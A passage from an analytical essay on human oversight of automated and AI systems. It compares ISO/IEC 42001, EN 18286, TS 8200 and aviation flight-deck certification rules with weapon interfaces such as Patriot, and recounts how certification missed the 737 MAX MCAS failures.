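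The controls on operation cover monitoring a system in use and keeping event logs. *AI system recording of event logs*, from the British consultancy AvISO, sets out the logging control. The organisation decides at which stages to keep logs, but must keep them at least while the system is in use. The guidance suggests recording the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and any outputs outside the intended range, but its examples do not include the user's response. If a target-nomination system logged only these entries, an investigator could not tell from the log whether anyone had checked an ordinary-looking target before approving it.

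*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes that standards also require logs with synchronised clocks and protection against tampering. For face recognition, the log would also identify the people who confirmed each match.

The remaining controls concern the people and companies involved with the system. According to IAPP's summary, they require the organisation to document information for users, communicate incidents, define responsible use, and use the system as intended. Under these controls, a Patriot battalion would presumably have needed a process for approving an unusual set-up such as automatic mode with the launchers on standby.

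The organisation also has to allocate responsibilities along its supply chain. The manufacturer and the army would therefore have to agree in advance who deals with problems that involve both the design of a screen and the staffing of the unit that uses it. This could help because the AI Act divides such problems between provider and deployer.

### What a certificate proves

The company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without testing whether a tired soldier can read its console in sunlight. The console might show its most urgent alert in small amber letters that are illegible at noon. The company could still be certified if it had an AI policy, its engineers had assessed the risk of missed alerts and judged it acceptable, and the auditor had found signed records of every step.

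*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats a certificate as evidence that an organisation has a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machinery, adds that the standard does not prescribe how to build such machines or how secure each component must be.

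The example leaves out the standard's requirement that the company evaluate whether its measures worked. If soldiers report that they cannot read the alert, an auditor should ask what the company did about it, and a company that ignored the reports could lose its certificate. But soldiers might not report the problem until after they have missed an alert in combat.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two broad ways to check oversight. One is for an assessor to use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and that there is a stop button. The other is an empirical study, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice its errors and correctly override them. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is much closer to the checklist, but only the study would reliably expose the amber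 letters.

A certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes, because the organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system. A company with a civilian and a military division could have only the civilian one certified. "Top management" would then mean the people who run that division, and the head of the weapons business would have no duties under the standard. Before relying on a defence supplier's certificate, a procurement officer should read its stated scope to see whether it covers the weapon, and the statement of applicability to see which controls the supplier left out.

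### What a product test misses

ISO/IEC 42001 has clauses on resources, competence and the planning of changes, so an Army unit certified under it would have had to account for the Army's cuts to Patriot crews' training and experience. A test of the product alone would have missed those cuts because they did not change the equipment.

Software updates strengthen the case for management standards. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a single evaluation at launch is not enough for AI, because developers keep updating their models and the data the models receive change over time. Yet repeating the full evaluation after each change can be too expensive. They propose that standards specify what an organisation can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing, and which changes are serious enough for a formal reassessment.

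Suppose an update makes a target-nomination system propose twice as many targets per hour. The screen would look the same and pass the same readability test, but operators would have half as long to review each target. An annual audit would probably find this too late, but a commander who monitored the workload every day could add staff or slow the software down.

The weakness is that the organisation largely judges its own needs. The Army presumably thought its reduced training was adequate. Under a management standard, it would have had to record and review its reasons, and an outside auditor could have questioned them. But the auditor would have had no minimum number of training hours to enforce.

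### Why Europe wrote its own quality standard

In March 2026 CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changing its text. This did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard for compliance with the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management for AI providers. They announced its publication in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the standard gained its legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it.

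The definitions show why ISO/IEC 42001 is not sufficient for the EU AI Act. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. In the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. The draft defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act and contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality includes what customers expect. A provider therefore could not defend a poor interface by showing that its customers were happy with it.

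The draft also connects the company's processes to its products by requiring a provider to determine which AI systems its quality management covers and document how it meets each of the Act's essential requirements, including human oversight. The provider can follow a harmonised standard if one exists, and prEN 18229-3 may become the one for oversight. If it uses another method, it has to justify its measures with objective evidence that they meet the requirement. If the console with the amber letters had been a high-risk civilian product, the company would have needed evidence that people could oversee it.

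The draft AI Act standard reuses several clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 in modified form and has an annex that maps the two standards to each other. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS expects that most organisations already following ISO/IEC 42001 can adapt what they have rather than start again.

A defence ministry could copy this structure, but the AI Act does not apply to purely military products, so the ministry would have to write its own list of essential requirements, which is the most important part. It would also need rules for its own forces as users of AI, because EN 18286, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, covers only providers.

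The requirements would probably have to be specific to weapons. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can require risk management, documentation and means of oversight, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every field. For example, a tool for medical diagnosis would need a lower miss rate than one for content moderation. They propose adding a profile for each sector, which takes its test methods from the general standard and sets its own limits. A profile for air defence could specify how quickly an operator must be able to notice a change of mode.

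### Controllability

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification that deals more directly with the AI system itself. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it applies to all types of organisations, and it expressly includes government agencies. It describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight" and sets two conditions for it. The system must represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

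The loss of the F-18 in 2003 shows the difference between the two conditions. The launchers went to ready when the tactical director ordered it, so the equipment accepted instructions. But if the displays did not make clear that the batteries were still in automatic mode, the system did not meet the first condition.

The batteries worked as designed when they fired. TS 8200 distinguishes being safe from operating as specified, so a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still be in an unsafe state. A system can also fail without being in an unsafe state, as when credit software blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay.

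TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It also defines an "out of control" state, which is unsafe by definition, as one in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for instance because communications have failed. A drone with a jammed radio link would be out of control in this sense even if it were following its orders perfectly. Anyone who wants autonomous weapons to operate without a link, as *Meaningful Human Command* proposes, would have to reject or rewrite this definition.

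TS 8200 is also useful on handovers. It defines a transfer of control as one controller releasing "control points" and another taking them over, possibly with a confirmation. Control points are the parts of the interface where a controller can act, such as a switch. Taking over a stop switch and pressing it are separate steps, and each takes time. The specification covers how to estimate the cost of a transfer, including the time it takes, and how to reduce uncertainty on both sides. Its introduction says only that a transfer should ideally happen within "reasonable" time, which does not help a Patriot officer who may have ten seconds.

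Designers have to verify and validate controllability through functional and non-functional testing and retrospective validation. But TS 8200 acknowledges that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so the system may always have states that its developers have not identified.

A weapons buyer would have to add at least two requirements to TS 8200. The first is that the controller be human, since the specification also allows "another external agent", such as a second computer. The second is a more detailed standard for the display. An unreadable alert would arguably fail the condition that the system represent its state, but TS 8200 mainly covers the functions that make control possible and refers to another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, for the quality of the interface.

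A draft standard, ISO/IEC 42105, should fill the first gap. According to its catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) extends TS 8200 with guidance on human control and monitoring. Work began in August 2023, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. BSI still lists the November draft, and the finished standard does not appear to be out. Because it is guidance, an auditor will probably not be able to certify a weapon interface against it, but a defence ministry could write parts of it into a contract as requirements.

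## What must an aircraft manufacturer prove about a flight deck?

An aircraft manufacturer must show a regulator that pilots can use the screens on its flight deck, whereas a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without showing that people can read its screens. In the United States, this duty comes from section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1302), part of the airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a nearly identical rule, CS 25.1302.

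Both rules are based on recommendations made in June 2004 by a committee that advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA adopted the recommendations in 2006, and the FAA followed in 2013. The FAA announced its rule in *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which explains that crew performance and error had been significant factors in most accidents involving large airliners. Flight deck design can make such errors more likely.

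On the same day, the FAA published guidance in advisory circular AC 25.1302-1, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which has the same title as the notice. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply, but manufacturers can propose others. According to the circular, regulators used to accept features known to contribute to errors, on the grounds that training or procedures would make up for them. The FAA now considers this approach often inappropriate.

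### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

The current American text, in the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, begins by requiring the applicant, usually the manufacturer, to show that qualified crew members trained on the equipment can safely perform every task associated with its intended function. The intended function is what the manufacturer declares the equipment does for its user. The applicant must show this for each item individually and in combination with the rest of the flight deck. A new display might be clear on its own but use a symbol that means something else on the neighbouring screen.

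Paragraph (a) requires controls and information for all of these tasks. Cessna, which makes business jets, took this to mean that the flight manual must describe every function. The FAA replied that the installed equipment, rather than the manual, has to give the crew the information they need. A warning in the manual would not satisfy paragraph (a), though a provider might hope that one is enough under the AI Act.

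Paragraph (b) requires controls and information to be clear and unambiguous, with a precision that suits the task. Too much precision can be a fault, because extra digits make a display harder to read. Access must match the urgency, frequency and duration of each task, so a setting that pilots rarely need can sit in a submenu unless they need it urgently. The FAA's circular adds that the controls for regaining command of the aeroplane should be usable even in dense smoke and severe vibration.

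The same paragraph requires that pilots be able to see the effects of their own actions whenever safety depends on it. If they need to know what a system did after someone moved a switch, showing the switch's position is not enough.

Paragraph (c) requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene in a manner that suits the task. Pilots should know what the system is doing and why, but they do not have to know the computer code. The circular suggests that displays for automated systems answer three questions: "What is it doing?", "What is it trying to do?" and "What is it going to do next?"

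Systems with several modes can easily fail this test, because the same action may have different results in different modes. One example is the order to ready the launchers before Patriot shot down the F-18. A designer who followed the circular would always display the current mode and make clear what each action would do in it.

The circular exempts "automatic systems" from paragraph (c). These are systems that need little or no human interaction once switched on, such as digital engine controls and yaw dampers, which reduce an aeroplane's side-to-side swaying. The exemption is reasonable for an engine controller, because pilots do not supervise its individual decisions. But if a defence ministry copied it, a manufacturer could argue that an autonomous weapon system also runs by itself after activation, and so needs neither predictable behaviour nor a means of intervention.

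Even good crews with good equipment make mistakes, so paragraph (d) requires the equipment to help them manage, to the extent practicable, the mistakes that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. The equipment might let the crew notice and undo an error, or make the effects obvious while the aeroplane can still fly and land safely. A guard over a switch can discourage an error, and software can reject an impossible radio frequency before it has any effect. The word "practicable" limits such protections. For example, the FAA does not want so many guards on an engine's shut-down control that the crew cannot stop a burning engine in time.

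The American text excludes four kinds of error from paragraph (d):

- skill-related errors in controlling the aeroplane manually;
- errors that result from malicious decisions, actions or omissions;
- errors that arise from reckless decisions, actions or omissions showing a substantial disregard for safety;
- errors that result from acts or threats of violence, including actions under duress.

EASA's shorter text excludes the same skill-related errors but otherwise lets the manufacturer assume that the crew is "acting in good faith". The FAA intends the two versions to have the same effect. It thinks aircraft designers can't reasonably be expected to anticipate and prevent the consequences of violence, but weapon interfaces are normally used in violent settings.

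The rule also covers deliberate mistakes made in good faith. For example, a crew may choose to ignore a real alarm because it has sounded falsely so often, and the fault may lie in the design that produced too many false alarms. The rule therefore covers too little trust in a machine as well as too much, while Article 14 of the AI Act does not expressly cover too little.

### Planning the evidence

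A manufacturer might want to add a mode to an airliner's autopilot. Pilots currently turn a knob to set the rate of descent in feet per minute. In the new mode, the same knob sets the angle of descent in degrees. A small window above the knob shows the target, and a label on the main screen shows the mode. In the first version of the design, the window shows "3.0" for both 3,000 feet per minute and three degrees.

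At a groundspeed of 140 knots, an aircraft descending at three degrees loses about 740 feet per minute. A pilot who set "3.0" in the wrong mode would descend four times as fast as intended.

Under the FAA's circular, the manufacturer first describes the intended function and the related tasks. Saying that a display will "enhance situation awareness" is too vague, since very different displays could do that. The manufacturer could instead write that the display shows which descent mode the autopilot is following and what target the pilot has set. The tasks would include choosing a mode, setting the target, checking that the aeroplane follows it, noticing if the autopilot changes mode by itself, and taking over manually. The manufacturer should also state which decisions it expects pilots to base on the display, what other information they will need, and what it assumes about their abilities.

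The manufacturer then judges how much scrutiny the feature needs, which depends on integration, complexity and novelty. An autopilot interacts with many other systems. The circular lists a knob with several modes as an example of complexity. Giving an existing knob a second use changes the crew's task, which counts towards novelty even though descent angles are not new in aviation. A simple change might need only a drawing and a comparison with an approved design, but this one will need trials with pilots.

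The next step is to work out what could go wrong. In a predictive human error analysis, specialists go through each task, ask what mistake a competent pilot could make, and check whether the pilot would notice and could correct it. CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*, guidance that the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities agreed in 2022 after applying the rule differently, gives an example. One screen shows weather up to 300 nautical miles away and another only up to 100, which may confuse the crew. The remedy is not obvious at this stage, so the proposed next step is a simulator trial to see whether crews interpret the weather correctly.

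For the autopilot, part of the resulting plan might look like this:

| Possible problem | Relevant requirement | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pilot mistakes feet per minute for degrees | Clear and unambiguous information, (b)(1) | Simulator trials with several crews |
| A pilot does not notice that the autopilot has changed mode | Awareness and predictable behaviour, (b)(3) and (c)(1) | Simulator trial with an unexpected mode change |
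| A pilot cannot take over quickly | Means of intervention, (c)(2) | Simulator trial, then flight test |
| A pilot sets the wrong target and leaves it | Error management, (d) | Error analysis, then simulator trial |
| Sunlight washes out the mode label | Clear and usable information, (b) | Analysis of sun angles, then bench test |
| A short pilot cannot reach the knob | Accessible controls, (b)(2) | Mock-up or computer model |

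The manufacturer proposes the plan to the authority, and the two agree on which evidence will count. The FAA recommends involving the authority as early as possible, because a manufacturer that waits may spend a lot of money on a feature that turns out not to comply.

### From the mock-up to the aeroplane

Reach and legibility in sunlight are easier to prove. A mock-up can show whether people between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach the knob. To test whether the label is legible, engineers calculate the angles at which the sun could hit the screen and reproduce the worst lighting in a laboratory. This test would have shown that the console's amber letters were illegible.

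If the knob is identical to one on an approved aeroplane, the manufacturer can also submit a statement of similarity to avoid repeating the earlier work. This has limits, because two features approved on separate aeroplanes may clash on the same flight deck.

The manufacturer needs a simulator to test for the mode confusion. It writes a realistic scenario that is likely to provoke the error, such as one where an air traffic controller changes the approach late and the crew have to switch modes quickly. CATA's guidance sets a minimum of three to five crews, depending on the trial, because people differ too much to rely on one crew. The crews should represent a wide range of training and experience, and the authority approves how the manufacturer selects them. Nobody may tell the crews beforehand which failures or events to expect, and company pilots who take part have to behave like ordinary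 airline pilots.

A trained observer records the crews' errors, hesitation, slow reactions and remarks that suggest a misunderstanding. Afterwards the observer asks neutral questions to find out what the pilots intended. According to CATA, questionnaires alone are not enough because crews are not necessarily aware of all their mistakes. The Patriot soldiers, who ranked automation bias low, may also have been unaware of some of their mistakes, and a simulator trial could check this.

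Suppose two of five crews select 3,000 feet per minute when they mean three degrees, and only one of them notices. The FAA has no pass mark for this result. According to its circular, the design, procedures or training may need to change, but the scenario may also have been unrealistically hard, or the crews may have had too little training before the trial. A trial without any errors would also be inconclusive, since the scenario may have been too easy.

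The identical numbers are the likely cause here, so the manufacturer changes the window to show "3.0°" in one mode and "3000 FPM" in the other, then repeats the trial. It could also make pilots confirm every mode change. But the circular warns against adding too many protections, because crews may find ways around those that become a nuisance, with unintended effects.

The circular calls trials on a provisional design "evaluations". The manufacturer usually runs them without an official present and sends the FAA a report. "Tests" use equipment that conforms to the final design, and an FAA certifying official is present. A flight in the actual aeroplane is the most realistic test but gives the least control over conditions. The manufacturer cannot control the weather, and some failures are too dangerous to try in the air. Flight tests therefore work best as final confirmation of what earlier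 trials have shown.

CATA generally rejects a plan that relies on one test at the end, but the authorities disagree about how much credit to give earlier trials. In Europe, most of the evidence comes from the development phase, which allows a thorough search for problems while the design can still change. The FAA prefers to reserve the right to evaluate the finished version. A weapons programme would have good reason to test both during development and at the end, since late changes are expensive and a prototype console may differ from the one soldiers receive.

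### Industry's objections

None of the companies that commented on the American rule opposed it. Cessna called its content "good and valuable" but expected the documentation to be a large burden. It also thought the criteria were highly subjective and would lead to disagreements between authorities, and even between offices of the same authority. The FAA replied that the lack of any criteria caused such differences, and that experience would refine the methods.

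Cessna was at least partly right, because the authorities later interpreted the rule differently from one another, which is why they needed the CATA guidance. But the FAA's answer was also fairly sound, because the authorities could resolve much of the disagreement without changing the rule, by agreeing on matters such as the number of crews and the use of questionnaires.

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, said that very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule by then. Few companies had designed a whole new airliner since 2006, and most projects changed an existing type. The FAA lets a manufacturer keep to older standards for such a project if, for example, the change is not significant or meeting the latest standards would not materially improve safety. A pilot may therefore fly an aeroplane built after 2013 whose flight deck never went through the whole process.

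Certification also requires human factors specialists. The FAA often lets authorised people and organisations in industry judge compliance on its behalf, but Cessna saw no clear way to do this for human factors and feared long waits for the FAA's few experts. A defence ministry certifying weapon interfaces would face the same choice between hiring enough experts of its own and relying on people the manufacturer pays.

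### Which alerts deserve attention first

A separate rule covers alerts. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) divides them into three categories according to how urgently the crew must know and act:

| Alert | When the crew must be aware | When the crew must respond | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
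| Advisory | Awareness needed, but not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

The categories depend on what the crew has to do, which does not always match how serious the fault sounds. In a policy document published by EASA, specialists concluded that when an aeroplane loses its guidance during an instrument approach, the pilots have to know at once but do not always have to act at once. Under the rule's definitions, that points to a caution.

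Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence each one, unless the rules require it to be continuous. The alert must disappear when the condition ends.

The rule also requires designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts. If a fault in the alerting system causes an alert that will not stop, the crew must have a way to suppress it that they could not operate by accident or out of habit. A clear message must then show that the alert is suppressed.

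Designers must limit the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for anything other than alerts, so that these colours keep their meaning. The Patriot console that Bertuccelli analysed used red and amber to show the identity of tracks, so an amber alert would have competed for attention with every unknown aircraft in the area. A weapons designer therefore could not adopt the aviation colours without recolouring the tracks. The military colours may still be appropriate, since a hostile track may well need an immediate response.

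### How many people it takes

The manufacturer also has to establish the minimum crew. Section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew* (2014), bases this on each crew member's workload, how easily they can reach and operate the necessary controls, and the kind of operation. An appendix to the regulations, *Criteria for determining minimum flight crew* (2011), lists the basic functions that create the workload, such as controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions and navigating. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1523-1* (1993), workload is usually the main factor in the decision, although evaluating it is far less straightforward than checking the controls.

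Some manufacturers also tried to address only workload in their work on 25.1302. A pilot with plenty of time can still misread "3.0", and all four authorities behind CATA's guidance consider addressing workload alone insufficient.

Unlike the AI Act, the minimum crew rule deals with screen design and staffing together. The manufacturer must show that a particular number of people can manage a particular flight deck, and an airline may not fly with fewer. The FAA's guidance also covers design changes likely to increase a crew member's workload substantially. An update that made a target-nomination system propose twice as many targets per hour would be a change of that kind.

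### Equipment failures have numbers, human errors do not

Section 25.1309 covers system safety, and the FAA revised it in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Its basic principle, set out in *AC 25.1309-1*, is that the more severe the hazard from a failure, the less likely the failure must be. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Hazardous failures, the next category down, are limited to about one in ten million, and major failures to about one in 100,000.

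Engineers can show that a system meets such figures because they know how often its parts fail and can combine the rates. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion.

The FAA sets no comparable figures for pilots. Its circular on 25.1302 states that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors, or all the sequences of events that may involve them. A manufacturer that wants to use numbers must show that its approach is valid. Otherwise, it examines crew errors separately from equipment failures and shows how the design prevents the errors, reveals them or limits their effects.

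Simulator trials could not supply the missing numbers. If one crew in ten would make a certain mistake, there is a 59% chance that none of the five crews in a trial would make it. For a mistake that one crew in a thousand would make, the chance is 99.5%. Trials are good for finding common problems and their causes, but they cannot prove that an error will be rare.

Human errors are also harder to treat as independent. Two pilots who look at the same misleading display may well make the same mistake, so a second pilot does not reduce the risk the way a second computer does. Suppose the software in a target-nomination system misidentifies one object in 100, and its operator misses one in ten planted mistakes during a trial. Multiplying these rates gives one missed mistake per 1,000 objects, but the true rate may be higher. A blurred image that misleads the software can also mislead the operator,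 which may make real mistakes harder to catch than planted ones.

Both approaches apply when equipment fails and the crew has to respond. Section 25.1309 requires the aircraft to warn the crew of unsafe conditions and let them take corrective action. A safety assessment may therefore assume that pilots will recognise a failure and respond correctly, an assumption that was wrong in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

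### Adding machine learning

Certification is easier if engineers can describe in advance how the equipment will behave, and machine learning makes that harder to do. Under paragraph (c) of 25.1302, pilots must be able to predict the system's behaviour but do not need to follow its internal logic, so a neural network that behaves consistently might pass. However, the manufacturer will find it hard to show that the network will also behave consistently in untested conditions.

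EASA has been developing guidance on AI in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, published in March 2024, develops "learning assurance", which broadly means evidence that the developers have controlled the data and the training well enough for the model to do its job. It also covers explainability and ethics assessment. When John Franklin announced the paper on EASA's website, he wrote that working with AI as a team requires new guidance on human factors, so EASA evidently considers the existing flight-deck guidance insufficient.

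EASA sorts AI into four levels by its relationship to the human user:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information automatically, without direct interaction with the user or any link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists people in gathering information, analysing it or making decisions.
- Level 2 cooperates or collaborates with people, and makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
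- Level 3 operates with limited or no real-time intervention by the user.

FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, looks like an example of Level 1. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes how the software helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, emphasises that the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. A target-nomination system that ranks aircraft for a strike has a similar relationship to its user. Patriot in automatic mode would be closer to Level 2, and an autonomous weapon system without a communications link would be closer to Level 3.

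The levels describe what the person does, but not whether the person has time to do it. One Level 2 system could give its user a minute to intervene, and another could give half a second. A Level 1 system can still be risky, because a crew may follow its bad advice. A weapons authority that used the scale would also have to assess the time available to intervene and the consequences of an error.

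EASA began to turn its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with detailed specifications and guidance on "artificial intelligence trustworthiness" (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for requirements on AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teams (Level 2). The general standards cover assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that the requirements do not depend on a particular technology and cover transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life.

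The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan found in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal is also deliberately general. A second one will apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that it was planned for 2026. EASA's list of texts to amend includes the rules on pilots, air traffic control and aerodromes, as well as all related certification specifications. Until EASA makes those amendments, a manufacturer cannot look up what the AI framework changes in CS 25.1302.

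Guidance on Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3 of its concept paper for ten weeks of public comment. The draft covers operations in which the user may be remote or absent, and adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Civil aviation does not yet have settled rules for systems that act without a supervisor.

The AI Act applies to aviation only through aviation law. The Act's annex of regulated products includes aviation, but Article 14 does not apply directly to an AI system on a flight deck. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it makes aviation rules about AI systems that serve as safety components. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements,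 and wants the framework to be usable later in parts of aviation that Article 108 does not cover.

Aviation regulators only have to "take into account" the Act's requirements, so they can build on 25.1302, which already requires predictable behaviour and a means of intervention, rather than copy Article 14 word for word. For example, they could replace Article 14's "stop" button with a safe return to manual flight. Military aircraft have their own airworthiness codes, so Article 108 does not extend the Act's requirements to them.

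## Have these rules produced effective oversight in civilian use?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, and the pilots did not respond in the way assumed during certification. The crashes are the most serious evidence against the way regulators apply the flight-deck rules, although airliners are otherwise very safe. The AI Act's oversight rules have no record yet, so the evidence on them comes from research on how well people catch machines' mistakes.

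### What the software did

The MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. During development, Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the aeroplane flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Without a correction, the design might not have met the FAA's handling requirements. Boeing's solution included a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

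*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed this function. It explains that MCAS activated when pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor measured an angle of attack above a threshold. MCAS then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if they did so and the measured angle stayed too high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

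Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. The aeroplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands first among its safety issues.

### Four seconds to respond

After the second crash, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the assumed response time to guidance for test pilots. To imitate an ordinary crew, a test pilot who causes a malfunction waits before correcting it, usually allowing one second to recognise the problem and three to react.

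Manufacturers seem to have treated this waiting time as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The first automatic movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds, which at the same rate is about two and a half degrees each.

The panel found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Automation has since become more reliable, so crews have less reason to watch it that closely. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond.

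The experiments that the panel did find indicated that pilots respond more slowly than the guidance assumes. In several FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a 2013 NASA study, working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

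Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily notice the problem from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and then follow a memorised procedure. On this basis it classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. Under the FAA's current guidance, a major failure may happen up to 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. An optimistic assumption about the crew can therefore greatly lower the reliability required of the equipment.

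Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but only by making the stabiliser move. It did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not get the other alarms that a real fault would have set off.

### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. This set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer had to ask air traffic control for the plane's altitude.

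After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and MCAS started again. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes until they retracted them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, though only partly for the last few, and the aeroplane crashed into the sea.

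A different crew had faced the same fault on the aeroplane's previous flight. After several activations they noticed that the aeroplane was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight. Boeing had relied on crews responding this way, but had assumed they would do so faster.

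Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing what a false angle-of-attack reading could do and instructing pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, killing all 157 people on board. This time the sensors differed by 59 degrees. The captain only partly corrected the first MCAS movement. After a second one, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aeroplane was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The hand-turned trim wheel becomes harder to move as speed increases and as the aeroplane gets further out of trim.

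About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB, which relied on the preliminary accident reports, concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed" (Flight Safety Foundation).

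### Why certification missed it

Section 25.1302 requires automated equipment to behave predictably and let the crew intervene, so it should have covered MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing never identified MCAS as having to comply with the section, and nobody assessed it or designed a human factors trial for it. The aeroplane's official data sheet nevertheless implied that the section applied to the whole aircraft.

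The MAX was legally a change to a design first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to examine only what it had changed and whatever those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so the process did not require Boeing to examine how they affected MCAS. The panel recommended that future reviews also include the parts of an aircraft that affect whatever was changed.

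Separate groups of FAA staff each received only fragments of information about MCAS. The draft operating manual for pilots described MCAS but the final version did not, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of what the system did. The FAA had also delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly worked under undue pressure, and it employed very few human factors specialists.

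Because nobody applied 25.1302 to the part that failed, the case is weak evidence against the rule's text. It is much stronger evidence that the text is of little use if the manufacturer decides where it applies and the authority lacks the staff to notice an omission. Even a trial under 25.1302 could have missed the problem if Boeing had used the same simplified scenario as in its own simulator tests.

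### The reform of 2020

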